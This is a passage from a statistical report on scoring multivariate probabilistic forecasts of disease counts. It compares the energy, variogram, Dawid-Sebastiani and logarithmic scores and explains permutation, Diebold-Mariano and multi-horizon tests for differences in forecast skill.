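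An evaluator who has only samples can also choose a different score. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a project in which teams estimate how common each variant of the virus is. The evaluators simulate 10,000 vectors of variant counts from each forecast and use the energy score, which compares the simulated vectors' distances from the observed vector with their distances from one another. This score needs no probabilities and stays finite even if no simulated vector matches the observed one. The evaluators could also have computed a logarithmic score by averaging multinomial probabilities, since the simulated counts come from multinomial distributions, whose probabilities have an exact formula.

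### Fair comparisons and practical checks

Two models may receive different scores for the same forecast if the evaluator estimates their scores in different ways. The most harmful example is a makeshift repair of the counting estimator that replaces a probability of zero with $1/K$. With $K=1000$ simulations, no score can then exceed $\ln1000=6.9$. For the twelve districts with a shared rate, a model would score 6.9 almost every time under this repair, but 26.1 if scored exactly. The repaired score has the same faults as any capped score.

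Smaller distortions are harder to notice. A kernel estimate widens the forecast distribution, which can hurt a well-calibrated model and help an overconfident one. Fitting a normal distribution to a small ensemble also distorts the choice between models. Leutbecher and Baran cite earlier work showing that the uncorrected score then favours ensembles with too much spread. Even if two models use the same estimator and $K$, their biases cancel only if their relative variances are similar. A model with more random quantities in its simulated weeks will usually have the larger relative variance.

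The probabilities $q_k$ themselves provide most of the checks an evaluator needs. Their sample variance divided by $\hat p^2$ estimates $v$, and so gives a standard error and an approximate bias for every week's score. If $v/K$ is small, she can subtract the bias. A related measure is the effective number of paths,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k q_k\right)^2}{\sum_k q_k^2} ,$$

which is $K$ if all paths contribute equally and 1 if a single path dominates. For 1000 draws it is typically about 280 in the example of two districts with a shared rate and about 116 with twelve.

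These measures can look better than they should when the simulation has failed. The estimated standard error can't exceed 1 nat, which is its value when one path contributes everything. With twelve independent rates, the Taylor formula gives a standard error of 9.5 nats for 1000 draws, and no single run could produce an estimate that large. An effective number of paths in the single digits is therefore a reason to distrust both the score and its standard error. Repeating the simulation with new random numbers helps, and so does increasing $K$. Going from $K$ to $4K$ paths should lower the average score by about three quarters of the original bias, so a large fall means that $K$ was too small. The evaluator should check the weeks with the worst scores first, because surprising outcomes are the hardest to estimate.

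Exact results for the endemic-epidemic model also provide checks on the code. At a horizon of one week, the program should reproduce the exact product of negative binomial probabilities. At longer horizons, the means and covariances of the simulated counts should agree with their exact formulas.

Bracher and Held provide their methods in hhh4addon, a free R package that extends the surveillance package. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, describe a more general R package, which computes exact logarithmic scores for the Poisson, the negative binomial and many other distributions. It can also compute a kernel estimate of the logarithmic score from simulated values of a single quantity, but Jordan and colleagues warn that this estimate is fragile if the outcome falls in the tails, and recommend the mixture-of-parameters approximation where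 the model allows it. For vectors, scoringRules offers the energy and variogram scores. A forecaster who wants the multivariate logarithmic score can still use the package's negative binomial function for each district and path, add the results over districts, and combine the paths with the log-sum-exp formula.

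## Experiments on simulated data

In a simulation experiment, researchers choose the true distribution, draw outcomes from it, and measure how reliably a score ranks it above forecasts with known errors. They can't do this with real data because they don't know the true distribution. Most of these experiments test three scores that forecasters use instead of the logarithmic score when they can simulate outcomes but can't compute their probabilities.

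### The energy, variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores

The *energy score* extends the continuous ranked probability score to vectors. If $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{X}'$ are independent draws from the forecast and $\mathbf{y}$ is the observed vector, it is

$$\text{ES}=\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{y}\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{X}-\mathbf{X}'\| ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary straight-line distance. The first term penalises forecasts that are far from the outcome. The second gives back part of the penalty that comes from the forecast's own spread, so that an honest statement of uncertainty has the best expected score. The energy score is strictly proper for forecasts with finite means.

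The *variogram score* compares the differences between districts with the differences that the forecast implies:

$$\text{VS}_p=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2 .$$

The usual choices for the order $p$ are 0.5, 1 and 2. The score is proper but not strictly proper, because adding five cases to every district in a forecast leaves the differences, and therefore the score, unchanged.

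The multivariate *Dawid-Sebastiani score* uses only the forecast's mean vector $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\text{DS}=\ln\det\Sigma+(\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\boldsymbol\mu).$$

The determinant measures how spread out the forecast distribution is. The second term is the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast mean, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for the correlations. For a normal forecast, the score is twice the logarithmic score minus a constant. Like the version for a single quantity, it is proper but not strictly proper.

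A forecaster can estimate all three scores from simulated vectors alone. The Dawid-Sebastiani score requires more simulated vectors than there are counts in each vector, because otherwise the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. For the endemic-epidemic model, a forecaster can compute this score without simulation, because the means and covariances have exact formulas.

A small example shows how the scores treat dependence. Two districts each have either 0 or 10 cases, with equal probability. Forecast A gives a probability of 40% to each of the two matching pairs and 10% to each of the two mixed pairs. In forecast B, the districts are independent, so each of the four pairs has a probability of 25%. Suppose forecast A is right.

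| | Logarithmic (A, B) | Energy (A, B) | Variogram, $p=1$ (A, B) | Dawid-Sebastiani (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both districts have the same count | 0.92, 1.39 | 3.65, 4.27 | 8, 50 | 7.24, 8.44 |
| Only one district has 10 cases | 2.30, 1.39 | 5.41, 4.27 | 128, 50 | 10.99, 8.44 |
| Average | 1.19, 1.39 | 4.00, 4.27 | 32, 50 | 7.99, 8.44 |
| Increase from A to B | 16% | 7% | 56% | 6% |
| Average gap after 100 weeks, in standard errors | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

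The gaps between A and B under the energy and variogram scores are exactly proportional in this example, so the two scores provide the same evidence against B, even though the percentage change is eight times as large under the variogram score. A percentage change depends on where a score has its zero. If the health agency recorded cases in tens, the Dawid-Sebastiani averages would become −1.22 and −0.77. The gap would still be 0.45, but a percentage would make no sense.

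### Wrong correlations between two quantities

Much of the energy score's poor reputation comes from percentages like these. In *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, Pinson and Tastu (2013) simulated 1,000 outcomes from a normal distribution of two quantities and computed the score using 1,000 draws from each forecast. When the two quantities were perfectly correlated and the forecast treated them as independent, the energy score rose by only about 7%. When the true correlation was 0.8, the score rose by less than 4% if the forecast assumed independence and by less than 2% if it assumed a correlation of 0.4. The formulas they derive give a maximum rise of 7.4% for two quantities, and this maximum approaches 15% as the number of quantities grows.

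They contrast this with errors in the mean, whose effects were on a scale about 50 times as large as those of errors in the variance. However, their plot for the mean extends to errors of about 15 standard deviations, which would be obvious without a score. Comparing a score's sensitivity to different kinds of error requires errors that are equally serious by some common measure.

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, repeated the experiment but divided the average score difference by its standard error, which gives the statistic of the Diebold-Mariano test for comparing forecasts. With 512 outcomes and 16,384 draws per forecast, they first reproduced the small percentages. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score of order 1 by 25% and the Dawid-Sebastiani score by 175%. But the test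 statistics were much closer together. With a true correlation of zero, the energy score's statistic was about 4 or more once the forecast correlation reached 0.4 or −0.5. The Dawid-Sebastiani score, which is as good as the logarithmic score for normal distributions, reached that level at 0.4 and −0.4, and the variogram score at 0.6 and −0.5.

In their second experiment, Ziel and Berk made the errors equally serious by giving each of six wrong forecasts a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.35 nats from the true distribution, which had a correlation of 0.71. The wrong forecasts had independence, a correlation of 0.89, a variance of 0.48 or 2.63 times the true one, or shifted means. The experiment had 64 repetitions with 256 outcomes each. The average test statistics were about 5 to 9 for the Dawid-Sebastiani score and about 3 to 8 for the energy score. For the variogram score, they were 3 to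 9 for wrong variances and correlations, but the score did not detect the wrong means.

A third experiment used a distribution that was not normal. Someone takes a shower at six, seven or eight every morning, which adds a peak to that hour's electricity use. One wrong forecast gives each hour a one-in-three chance of a peak, independently of the others. Each hour's distribution is then right, but about 30% of mornings have no shower and 4% have three. Another wrong forecast is a normal distribution with the correct means and covariances. With 32 outcomes, the energy score's average statistic was between about 4 and 14 for all the wrong forecasts. The variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores could not always identify the true forecast, because they are not strictly proper. When Ziel and Berk raised the number of hours to nine, with 16 outcomes, nearly all the statistics fell, and only the energy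 score still separated the true forecast from every wrong one.

That experiment also shows that a sample-based score can need far more draws than the 50 or so that weather forecasters often have. The energy score's statistic levelled off at about 1,000 draws for three of the wrong forecasts, but may still have been rising at 16,384 for the two subtlest.

### Financial data and the choice of yardstick

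In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) fitted eight models to daily data on eight exchange rates, eight interest rates and eight commodity indices to get more realistic distributions. They refitted the models every quarter over periods of 11 to 19 years. They treated each model in turn as the truth, drew 5,000 outcomes from it, and used these to score all eight models' one-day-ahead forecasts.

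They measured sensitivity by the ratio of the models' average scores to the true model's score, and by the share of single outcomes on which a wrong model scored better than the true one. The error rates below are for one choice of true model, which has changing volatilities and correlations.

| Score | Average ratio to the true model's score | Outcomes on which a wrong model scored better |
|---|---|---|
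| Energy | 1.23 | 39–42% |
| Variogram, $p=0.5$ | 2.79 | 31–32% |
| Variogram, $p=1$ | 5.30 | 39–42% |
| Variogram, $p=2$ | 78.13 | 50–54% |

The variogram score of order 2 has by far the highest ratio and the worst error rate. A few very large scores largely determine its average, because it squares the differences between quantities and then squares the errors in those squared differences. Alexander and colleagues conclude that a high ratio is useless without a low error rate, and they prefer the variogram score of order 0.5 overall. Their conclusion supports Ziel and Berk's objection to percentages.

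A single outcome is weak evidence under any score, so the error rates are less alarming than they look. If two normal quantities have a correlation of 0.71, a forecast that treats them as independent gets a better logarithmic score than the true distribution on about 21% of outcomes. The error rates also don't measure the size of the score differences, which determines how quickly averaging over many weeks identifies the right forecast. Alexander and colleagues did not include the logarithmic score, so their experiment can't show how much an evaluator loses by using one of the scores they tested instead.

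### How much power the other scores lose

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured that loss. They built 19 kinds of error into forecasts of 16 to 4,096 quantities. For each kind of error and each number of quantities, they adjusted the size of the error until the logarithmic score had a *power* of 80%, meaning an 80% probability of detecting the error from 30 outcomes at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. They then calculated the other scores' power to detect the same error.

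In one of these tests, the forecast covered 16 quantities and ignored a correlation of 0.21 between every pair. It loses 1.02 nats on average, but the loss varies between outcomes with a standard deviation of 2.25 nats, so detecting the error this reliably takes about 30 outcomes. With 64 quantities, the same number of outcomes is enough to detect an ignored correlation of 0.07.

The table gives each score's power at its best number of simulated draws, averaged over the different numbers of quantities. The logarithmic score's power is 0.80 in every row by design.

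| Error in the forecast | Energy | Variogram | Dawid-Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean for every quantity | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Wrong standard deviation for every quantity (two versions) | 0.61–0.62 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Ignores equal correlations between all pairs | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Ignores correlations within separate pairs | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Right means and covariances, but one peak instead of two | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

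No alternative came close to the logarithmic score at detecting missing correlations. Of the alternatives, the Dawid-Sebastiani score did best, helped by the normally distributed data in those tests. Scoring each quantity separately with the continuous ranked probability score had a power of 0.08 or 0.09, barely above the false-alarm rate. Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the logarithmic score. The 156 weeks in the Berlin norovirus test, described earlier, would be too few.

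Stronger dependence is easier to detect. Marcotte and colleagues also fitted a model of 9,864 quantities to solar power production and treated the model as the truth. With 30 outcomes and only 100 draws per forecast, both the energy and the variogram score detected the removal of all correlations every time. When a small constant was instead added to every quantity in the forecast, the energy score's power was 0.19 and the variogram score's was 0.05.

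These results are more consistent than the papers' conclusions suggest. With two or three quantities and a few hundred outcomes, the energy score detects wrong correlations about as well as the variogram score, and its small percentage changes are no reason to avoid it. With 16 or more quantities, weak correlations and 30 outcomes, the energy score misses most errors that the logarithmic score would detect. A forecaster who can compute the probability of the observed vector should therefore use the logarithmic score. Its advantage is smaller if she has to estimate that probability by simulation, since Marcotte and colleagues computed the score from exact densities.

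Ziel and Berk responded to the energy score's weakness by proposing to score the marginal distributions and the dependence separately and multiply the results. This made the percentage changes larger, but in their experiments the plain energy score usually had the higher test statistic. The energy score can also be used for training. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (Chen, Lerch and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to produce whole paths of ten successive prices by minimising the energy score. A score that barely changes when the correlations are wrong does little to correct them during training.

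### What changes with counts

Nearly all of these experiments use continuous quantities, but *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015), by Michael Scheuerer and Thomas Hamill, also uses counts. They introduced the variogram score and compared three orders of it with the energy score and the Dawid-Sebastiani score, on vectors of 5 or 15 quantities whose true distribution was either normal or Poisson. According to Alexander and colleagues, only the variogram score of order 0.5 ranked the forecasts correctly in every case. With Poisson counts, each of the other scores sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one. A proper score can't favor a wrong forecast in expectation, so these errors must come from using a limited number of outcomes or draws.

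The energy and variogram scores measure distances in cases, so the units with the most cases dominate them. In the Berlin norovirus data, people aged 65 and over had about 25 times as many cases as children aged 5 to 14, so poor forecasts for the children would barely worsen either score. Weights or a transformation of the counts can correct this, but someone has to choose them. The logarithmic score needs no such choice, because it depends only on the forecast probability of the observed counts.

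The separate dependence score that Ziel and Berk propose is also weaker for counts, where it is proper but not strictly proper. It is strictly proper only for continuous quantities, because their dependence structure can be separated from the marginal distributions in exactly one way, whereas many dependence structures fit the same joint distribution of counts.

### Simulated norovirus counts with uneven infectiousness

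Moran and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the forecasts in this report's earlier examples. They used the multivariate logarithmic score on simulated counts for twelve districts and six age groups. Because some infected people pass a disease on to many others while most infect nobody, their *full model* gives each infected person a random infectiousness with mean 1 and variance $\theta$. As $\theta$ approaches zero, everyone becomes equally infectious and the full model becomes an ordinary endemic-epidemic model, the *reduced model*. A third, *naive* model has no epidemic component and serves as a seasonal baseline.

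All the data came from the full model. Combining four values of $\theta$ (0.05, 5, 15 and 40) with four values of the overdispersion parameter $\psi$ (0.05, 0.5, 1 and 3) gave 16 scenarios, each with 200 simulated data sets. The other settings imitated norovirus in Berlin. Each data set had 208 weeks for fitting the three models and another 52 weeks for testing them. The models received no new data during the test year, so the forecasts had horizons from 1 to 52 weeks.

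At $\theta=0.05$, the full and reduced models scored almost the same, even at long horizons. Moran and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern of contact between age groups matters little for such forecasts. The experiment is a weak test of this claim, because the reduced model started from the contact matrix that had generated the data and the full model could learn it, so neither had the pattern wrong. Still, the result shows that a forecaster loses little by estimating the contacts from case counts alone.

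The full model's lead grew with $\theta$ and shrank as $\psi$ rose. It was largest at $\theta=40$ and $\psi=0.05$, where the full model assigned the observed counts about 3.6 to 13.2 times the probability that the reduced model did. These ratios correspond to 1.3 to 2.6 nats for the whole vector, or 0.018 to 0.036 nats for each of the 72 counts. At $\theta=40$, about 82% of infected people have less than a hundredth of the average infectiousness, and a small minority cause nearly all the infections.

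The scenario with the largest lead is more extreme than real norovirus and well outside the range that the Berlin data support. When Moran and colleagues fitted the full model to the actual Berlin counts, they estimated $\theta$ at 6.9, with a 90% interval from 5.1 to 9.3, and $\psi$ at 0.19.

The lead also can't be attributed to forecasting dependence alone. Uneven infectiousness makes the counts in different cells rise together, but it also widens the distribution of each count. In a cell with an expected count of 3.5, of which 2.5 comes from five cases in the same cell last week, the variance is 4.1 if everyone is equally infectious and 56.6 if $\theta=40$. Moran and colleagues report only the joint score. Subtracting the scores of the 72 marginal distributions from it would have separated the two effects.

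### Is their estimate of the score valid?

Moran and colleagues estimate the score by averaging products of 72 probabilities over posterior draws. In their appendix, they justify the product by treating the counts as independent given the parameters and the training data. This assumption is correct for the naive model at every horizon, but for the reduced model only one week ahead.

For the full model, it is wrong even one week ahead, and the dependence it ignores can be strong. In the example above, suppose that each of the five cases would add 0.2 to the expected count in a neighbouring cell if it had average infectiousness. With $\theta=40$, the two cells' counts have a covariance of 20.

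For the product to be valid, each draw has to include, besides the parameters, simulated counts for every week before the target week and, for the full model, the infectiousness of the people infected in the last of those weeks. The method is then the Rao-Blackwellised estimator. The appendix doesn't specify whether the draws include these quantities, and its notation shows only parameters and training data. The published code should settle the question.

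The size of the full model's lead is indirect evidence that they simulated the infectiousness. If they had used its average instead, the full model would have forecast a variance of about 4 in a cell where the true variance was 57. The reduced model can widen its forecasts by estimating a higher $\psi$, so it would probably have scored better in the extreme scenario. This doesn't show whether they also simulated the counts in the intervening weeks. If they used expected counts there, both models' forecasts for distant weeks would be too narrow and would lack most of the dependence between cells. The scores beyond the first week would then not be those of the models' actual joint forecasts.

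Moran and colleagues consider the simulation error negligible compared with the variation between data sets, but they compare only the random part of the error, not the bias.

The design also confounds the forecast horizon with the time of year. The training data cover 208 weeks, exactly four of the simulated 52-week seasonal cycles, so every test year starts at the same point in the cycle. Forecasts 26 weeks ahead are therefore always for the same time of year, and forecasts 52 weeks ahead are always for half a year later. If the full model's lead changes between those horizons, the cause could be either the horizon or the season. Starting the forecasts at different times of year would separate the two.

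Because the full model generated the data, the experiment measures how much a forecaster gains by using that model when its account of infection is true. For numerical reasons, though, Moran and colleagues replaced the gamma distribution of infectiousness with a lognormal one when fitting the model. In the extreme scenario, where the full model had its largest lead over the reduced model, the 90% intervals for its central parameter, $\theta$, contained the true value in only 2% of data sets, compared with 93% at $\theta=5$ and the same $\psi$.

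## Testing whether a difference in scores is real

A forecaster can have the lower average score over a test period because her forecasts are better or because she was lucky in the weeks tested. A significance test estimates how often luck alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one. At horizons longer than one week, the result depends heavily on how the test treats scores from neighbouring weeks.

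### Paired differences

Let $d_t$ be forecaster A's score minus forecaster B's score for week $t$, so a negative difference means A scored better. Evaluators test the mean of these differences, $\bar d$, because an unexpected outbreak gives every forecaster a bad score and the subtraction removes most of this shared effect. Suppose each forecaster's joint score varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 3 nats, and the two series have a correlation of 0.95. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.95 nats. With 156 independent weeks, the standard error of $\bar d$ is 0.08 nats, compared with 0.34 nats if the evaluator ignored the pairing.

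### The permutation test

Bracher and Held use a permutation test that they take from Paul and Held (2011). It starts from the assumption that the two forecasters are equally good, so that in any week they could just as easily have had each other's scores. A paired test of this kind has four steps:

1. Compute the observed mean difference $\bar d$.
2. For each week, toss a coin and swap the two scores if it lands heads. A swap reverses the sign of $d_t$.
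3. Compute the mean of the new differences.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The *p-value* is the share of all the means, including the observed one, that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

When there are only a few weeks, an evaluator can check every pattern of swaps instead of tossing coins. Suppose the differences over six weeks are −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 nats, which add up to −1.4. Of the 64 possible patterns, six give a total of at least 1.4 in either direction, so the p-value is 6/64, or 0.094. Forecaster A did better in five of the six weeks, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven.

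The test assumes that A and B have equal average scores and that a difference of any given size is as likely to favour A as B. The second assumption fails if A is slightly better in most weeks and much worse in rare outbreaks, but this matters little over many weeks because the mean of many differences is close to normal. Flipping a separate coin for each week is a bigger problem because it makes the shuffled differences independent of one another even if the real ones were not, so the shuffled means vary too little.

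### Overlapping forecasts

A four-week-ahead forecast made in week 20 can't account for unexpected events in weeks 21 to 24, and one made in week 21 can't account for those in weeks 22 to 25. The two forecasts share three of their four unknown weeks, so if an outbreak in week 23 worsens A's score more than B's in the first comparison, it will probably do so in the second as well. In general, $h$-week-ahead forecasts made $k$ weeks apart share $h-k$ of their $h$ unknown weeks, and none once $k$ reaches $h$.

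As an illustration, suppose the correlation between differences $k$ weeks apart is $1-k/h$, falling in a straight line to zero at $k=h$. If a single difference has variance $\sigma^2$, then over a long run of $n$ weeks

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\left(1-\frac kh\right)\right]=\frac{h\,\sigma^2}{n}.$$

At $h=4$, the variance of the mean score difference is four times as large as it would be if the weeks were independent, so the standard error doubles. A run of 156 weeks then gives about the same precision as 39 independent weeks. Scoring only every fourth week would give the same standard error.

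Suppose A leads by an average of 0.24 nats for a vector of twelve districts, and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 nats. If the 156 weeks were independent, the lead would be 2.5 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.01. With the doubled standard error, the lead is 1.25 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.21. A test that ignores the overlap would raise a false alarm 33% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

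Real correlations may not follow a straight line. In the earlier persistence example, a forecaster who assumes a persistence of 0.9 when the truth is 0.8 is compared with the baseline. The variance of the mean difference in their scores is 2.3 times what it would be if the differences were independent at four weeks, and 3.4 times at eight. Even at one week, where the forecast periods don't overlap, it is 1.5 times as large, because her advantage depends on the current level of the outbreak, which changes slowly.

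Held and Meyer recommend a paired t-test or a permutation test only for independent forecasts, and the Diebold-Mariano test for a series of forecasts made several steps ahead. Bracher and Held used permutation tests at every horizon, so their p-values for horizons beyond one week may be too small.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published their test in 1995. It keeps the mean difference but replaces the ordinary variance with a *long-run variance*, which includes the correlation between weeks:

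1. Compute $\bar d$.
2. For each lag $k$ from 0 to some limit $L$, estimate the covariance between differences $k$ weeks apart, $\hat\gamma_k=\frac1n\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-k}-\bar d)$.
3. Combine them into the long-run variance, $\hat\omega=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{L}w_k\hat\gamma_k$, with weights $w_k$.
4. Divide the mean by its standard error, $\text{DM}=\bar d\big/\sqrt{\hat\omega/n}$, and compare the result with a standard normal distribution. Values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

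The original version uses $L=h-1$ and gives every lag full weight, but the estimated variance can then be negative. Bartlett weights, $w_k=1-k/(L+1)$, prevent this. *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (2022) prefers them when forecasts are few, because they ignore distant lags, whose covariances are hard to estimate from so little data. But they also shrink the covariances at near lags. In the four-week illustration, the variance should be 4 times its value under independence. Bartlett weights with $L=3$ give 2.75 even if every covariance is exactly right, and $L=12$ gives 3.6.

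According to *Forecasting*, the test works with many kinds of score and with errors that are correlated or far from normal, as long as the score differences have a stable mean and stable covariances. Seasonal diseases may not meet that condition. If one model is better mainly in severe winters, its advantage lasts for months at a time, and 156 weeks contain only three winters.

A second limitation, which Quaedvlieg (2019) notes in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, is that the theory for tests of this type covers models fitted once or refitted on a window of fixed length. It doesn't cover models refitted on all past data, as Bracher and Held's are. As the data accumulate, a model and a simpler special case of it can converge on the same forecasts, so the differences between their scores have almost no variance. Over a three-year test this is probably a smaller problem than the correlation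 between weeks.

Estimates of the long-run variance also tend to be too small in short series. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) measured this effect with simulated scores in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*. They estimated the variance with a *moving block bootstrap*, which repeatedly joins randomly drawn blocks of consecutive periods into a new series and recalculates the average. In one setting, each score had a correlation of 0.6 with the one before, which raises the variance of a mean fourfold, as in the four-week illustration. They checked how often a nominal 90% interval for a single comparison contained the true value.

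| Method | 100 periods | 400 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Treats periods as independent | 57–60% | 57–59% |
| Resamples blocks | 78–82% | 86% |

More data did not help the method that ignores correlation. Resampling blocks removed most of the error, but the intervals were still too narrow with 100 periods.

### Several horizons at once

An evaluator who tests eight horizons at the 5% level has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Tests at neighbouring horizons are correlated, which lowers that chance but makes false alarms tend to occur at several consecutive horizons.

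Quaedvlieg shows that testing each horizon separately can give erratic results, using the 170 US economic series on which Marcellino, Stock and Watson had compared direct and iterated forecasts. In models with four lags, the Diebold-Mariano test found a significant difference for almost half of the series at 19 months but for closer to 30% at 20 months, although there is no economic reason for the two horizons to differ so much.

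Quaedvlieg therefore defines two kinds of superiority across a set of horizons. A forecaster has *uniform* superiority if her expected score is better at every horizon. She has *average* superiority if a weighted average of her expected scores is better, so a good result at one horizon can make up for a bad one at another. To test average superiority, an evaluator averages each week's score differences over the horizons and applies the Diebold-Mariano test to the resulting series. For uniform superiority, the statistic is the smallest of the Diebold-Mariano statistics for the individual horizons, where positive values favour the forecaster in question. The statistic has to exceed a critical value, which comes from a block bootstrap that keeps all horizons of a week together.

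Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, explain a flaw in the bootstrap for uniform superiority. The bootstrap calculates the critical value as if the forecasters were equally good at *every* horizon. The smallest of many statistics is then usually negative, so the critical value can be negative too. But a forecaster who is far ahead at nine horizons and equal at the tenth also lacks uniform superiority. Her smallest statistic comes from the tenth horizon and behaves like a single draw from a standard normal distribution, so it often exceeds such a low critical value and the test wrongly finds her uniformly superior.

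For ten independent horizons, the critical value would be −0.65, and this forecaster would pass a nominal 5% test 74% of the time. Correlation between horizons reduces the error, but Monschang and colleagues still found severe distortions in simulations with correlated horizons.

Their remedy is to require every horizon's statistic to exceed the ordinary one-sided threshold, 1.645 at the 5% level. The claim that a forecaster is better at every horizon is false if the forecasters are equal at even one, and the test at that horizon already limits the risk of wrongly accepting the claim to 5%. They reanalysed four series that Quaedvlieg had used as examples. In two of them, the result remained significant only when the comparison was limited to the two-month horizon, and in the other two it was no longer significant. Quaedvlieg's finding of uniform superiority for iterated forecasts in about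 20% of the 170 series is therefore unreliable. The average test doesn't have this flaw, and it favoured iterated forecasts for 50% to 70% of the series.

Pohle and colleagues instead draw a band around the whole curve of score differences. A 90% *simultaneous* band has a 90% probability of containing the true differences at all horizons at once. They first resample blocks of weeks, keeping all horizons together, to get a standard error for each horizon. They then widen the usual 90% interval for a single horizon, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The *Bonferroni* band divides the 10% risk of error equally among the horizons, so with eight horizons it extends 2.50 standard errors on either side. The *sup-t* band uses the bootstrap distribution of the largest deviation at any horizon, so it can be narrower than the Bonferroni band when the horizons are strongly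 correlated.

In theory the sup-t band is more exact than the Bonferroni band, but Pohle and colleagues recommend Bonferroni for time series because its extra width partly offsets the underestimated variances. In simulations with 24 comparisons, 400 periods and a correlation of 0.3 between successive scores, Bonferroni bands covered all the true values 87% to 89% of the time, while separate 90% intervals did so only 20% to 23% of the time. With 100 periods and a correlation of 0.6, even the Bonferroni bands covered all the true values only 62% to 66% of the time.

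Pohle and colleagues usually draw their bands for percentage improvements over a benchmark, but they exclude the logarithmic score from this use because a density's score has no natural zero. The bands work equally well for plain score differences, which Pohle and colleagues consider hard to interpret, though differences in nats are less so.

### What an average over horizons hides

Averaging over horizons reduces many tests to one and suits a user who cares about all the horizons, but it requires complete data. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) averages over eight horizons and has to drop every year in which any of them is missing, which leaves 33 observations.

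The average also depends on which horizons it includes, and a few large differences can outweigh many small ones. The forecaster who assumes a persistence of 0.9 trails the baseline from four weeks onward, but she leads by an average of 0.050 nats over horizons of one to eight weeks. Over horizons of one to 52 weeks she still leads by an average of 0.003 nats, although she trails at 49 of the 52. An agency that needs forecasts two months ahead would choose the wrong forecaster if it relied on either average.

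Averaging over horizons can also hide a real advantage. Pohle and colleagues compared two models of US output growth, inflation and interest rates, one with time-varying parameters and one with fixed parameters. Averaged over eight quarterly horizons, the time-varying model improved the energy score by 6.2%, with a 90% interval from −2.3% to 14.7%, so the difference could be due to chance. One and two quarters ahead, the improvement was about 15%, and the simultaneous band was clearly above zero.

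### Evidence for a change of ranking

Concluding that two forecasters, A and B, change rank as the horizon lengthens requires significant evidence that A is better at some short horizon and that B is better at some longer one. If A leads significantly at one week but trails insignificantly at eight, its lead may only have shrunk to zero. A significant difference between the gaps at one and eight weeks isn't enough either, because a lead can shrink without reversing.

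If the evaluator chose the two horizons before seeing the scores, she can show that A is better at one and B at the other with an ordinary test at each, because both tests must succeed. If she picked them from a plot of the results, she needs a simultaneous band that lies entirely on A's side of zero at one horizon and entirely on B's side at the other. The test in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) is not quite enough, because it searches all months and horizons for any place where one forecast beats another. Even if it found such a place for each forecast, the two places could be different months at the same horizon.

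Pohle and colleagues compared two sets of temperature forecasts for Europe in 2022 at 31 horizons, from 6 to 186 hours. One set came from Pangu-Weather, an AI model, combined with a statistical method that turns its single-valued forecasts into probabilities. The other came from the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Judged by the continuous ranked probability score, the AI forecasts were significantly better up to about 100 hours and the physics-based ones beyond about 150, with no significant difference in between. The AI forecasts also had the better average score over all horizons, which hides this reversal.

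Few disease comparisons can expect such clear evidence, because the deficit on the far side of a crossing is often small. In the persistence example the reversal is real by construction, and the standard errors over 156 weeks, allowing for correlation, follow from the model:

| Horizon (weeks) | Expected lead of the 0.9 forecaster (nats) | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
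| 1 | 0.357 | 0.137 | 2.6 |
| 4 | −0.0025 | 0.109 | 0.0 |
| 8 | −0.036 | 0.076 | −0.5 |

Three years of data would usually be enough to detect her lead at one week. At eight weeks, an evaluator would need about 50 years of data for an even chance of a significant result. Scoring more districts helps unless their score differences are perfectly correlated, because the expected gap in the joint score grows faster than its standard error. With twelve independent districts like this one, about four years would give the same even chance at eight weeks.

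## Tests on past disease counts

In a retrospective test, researchers hide the later counts of past seasons from each model and score its forecasts of them. Unlike simulated counts, real counts contain dependence and surprises that nobody designed. But the researchers often know how the seasons turned out when they choose their models, and several hundred weeks of data may contain only three or four outbreaks. They also tend to use final counts, whereas a forecaster at the time would have had incomplete reports for the latest weeks. Held and Meyer call reporting delays and under-reporting perhaps the biggest challenge in epidemic forecasting.

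Three tests compare endemic-epidemic models with other methods at both short and longer horizons.

| Disease and place | Counts per week | Test period | Horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
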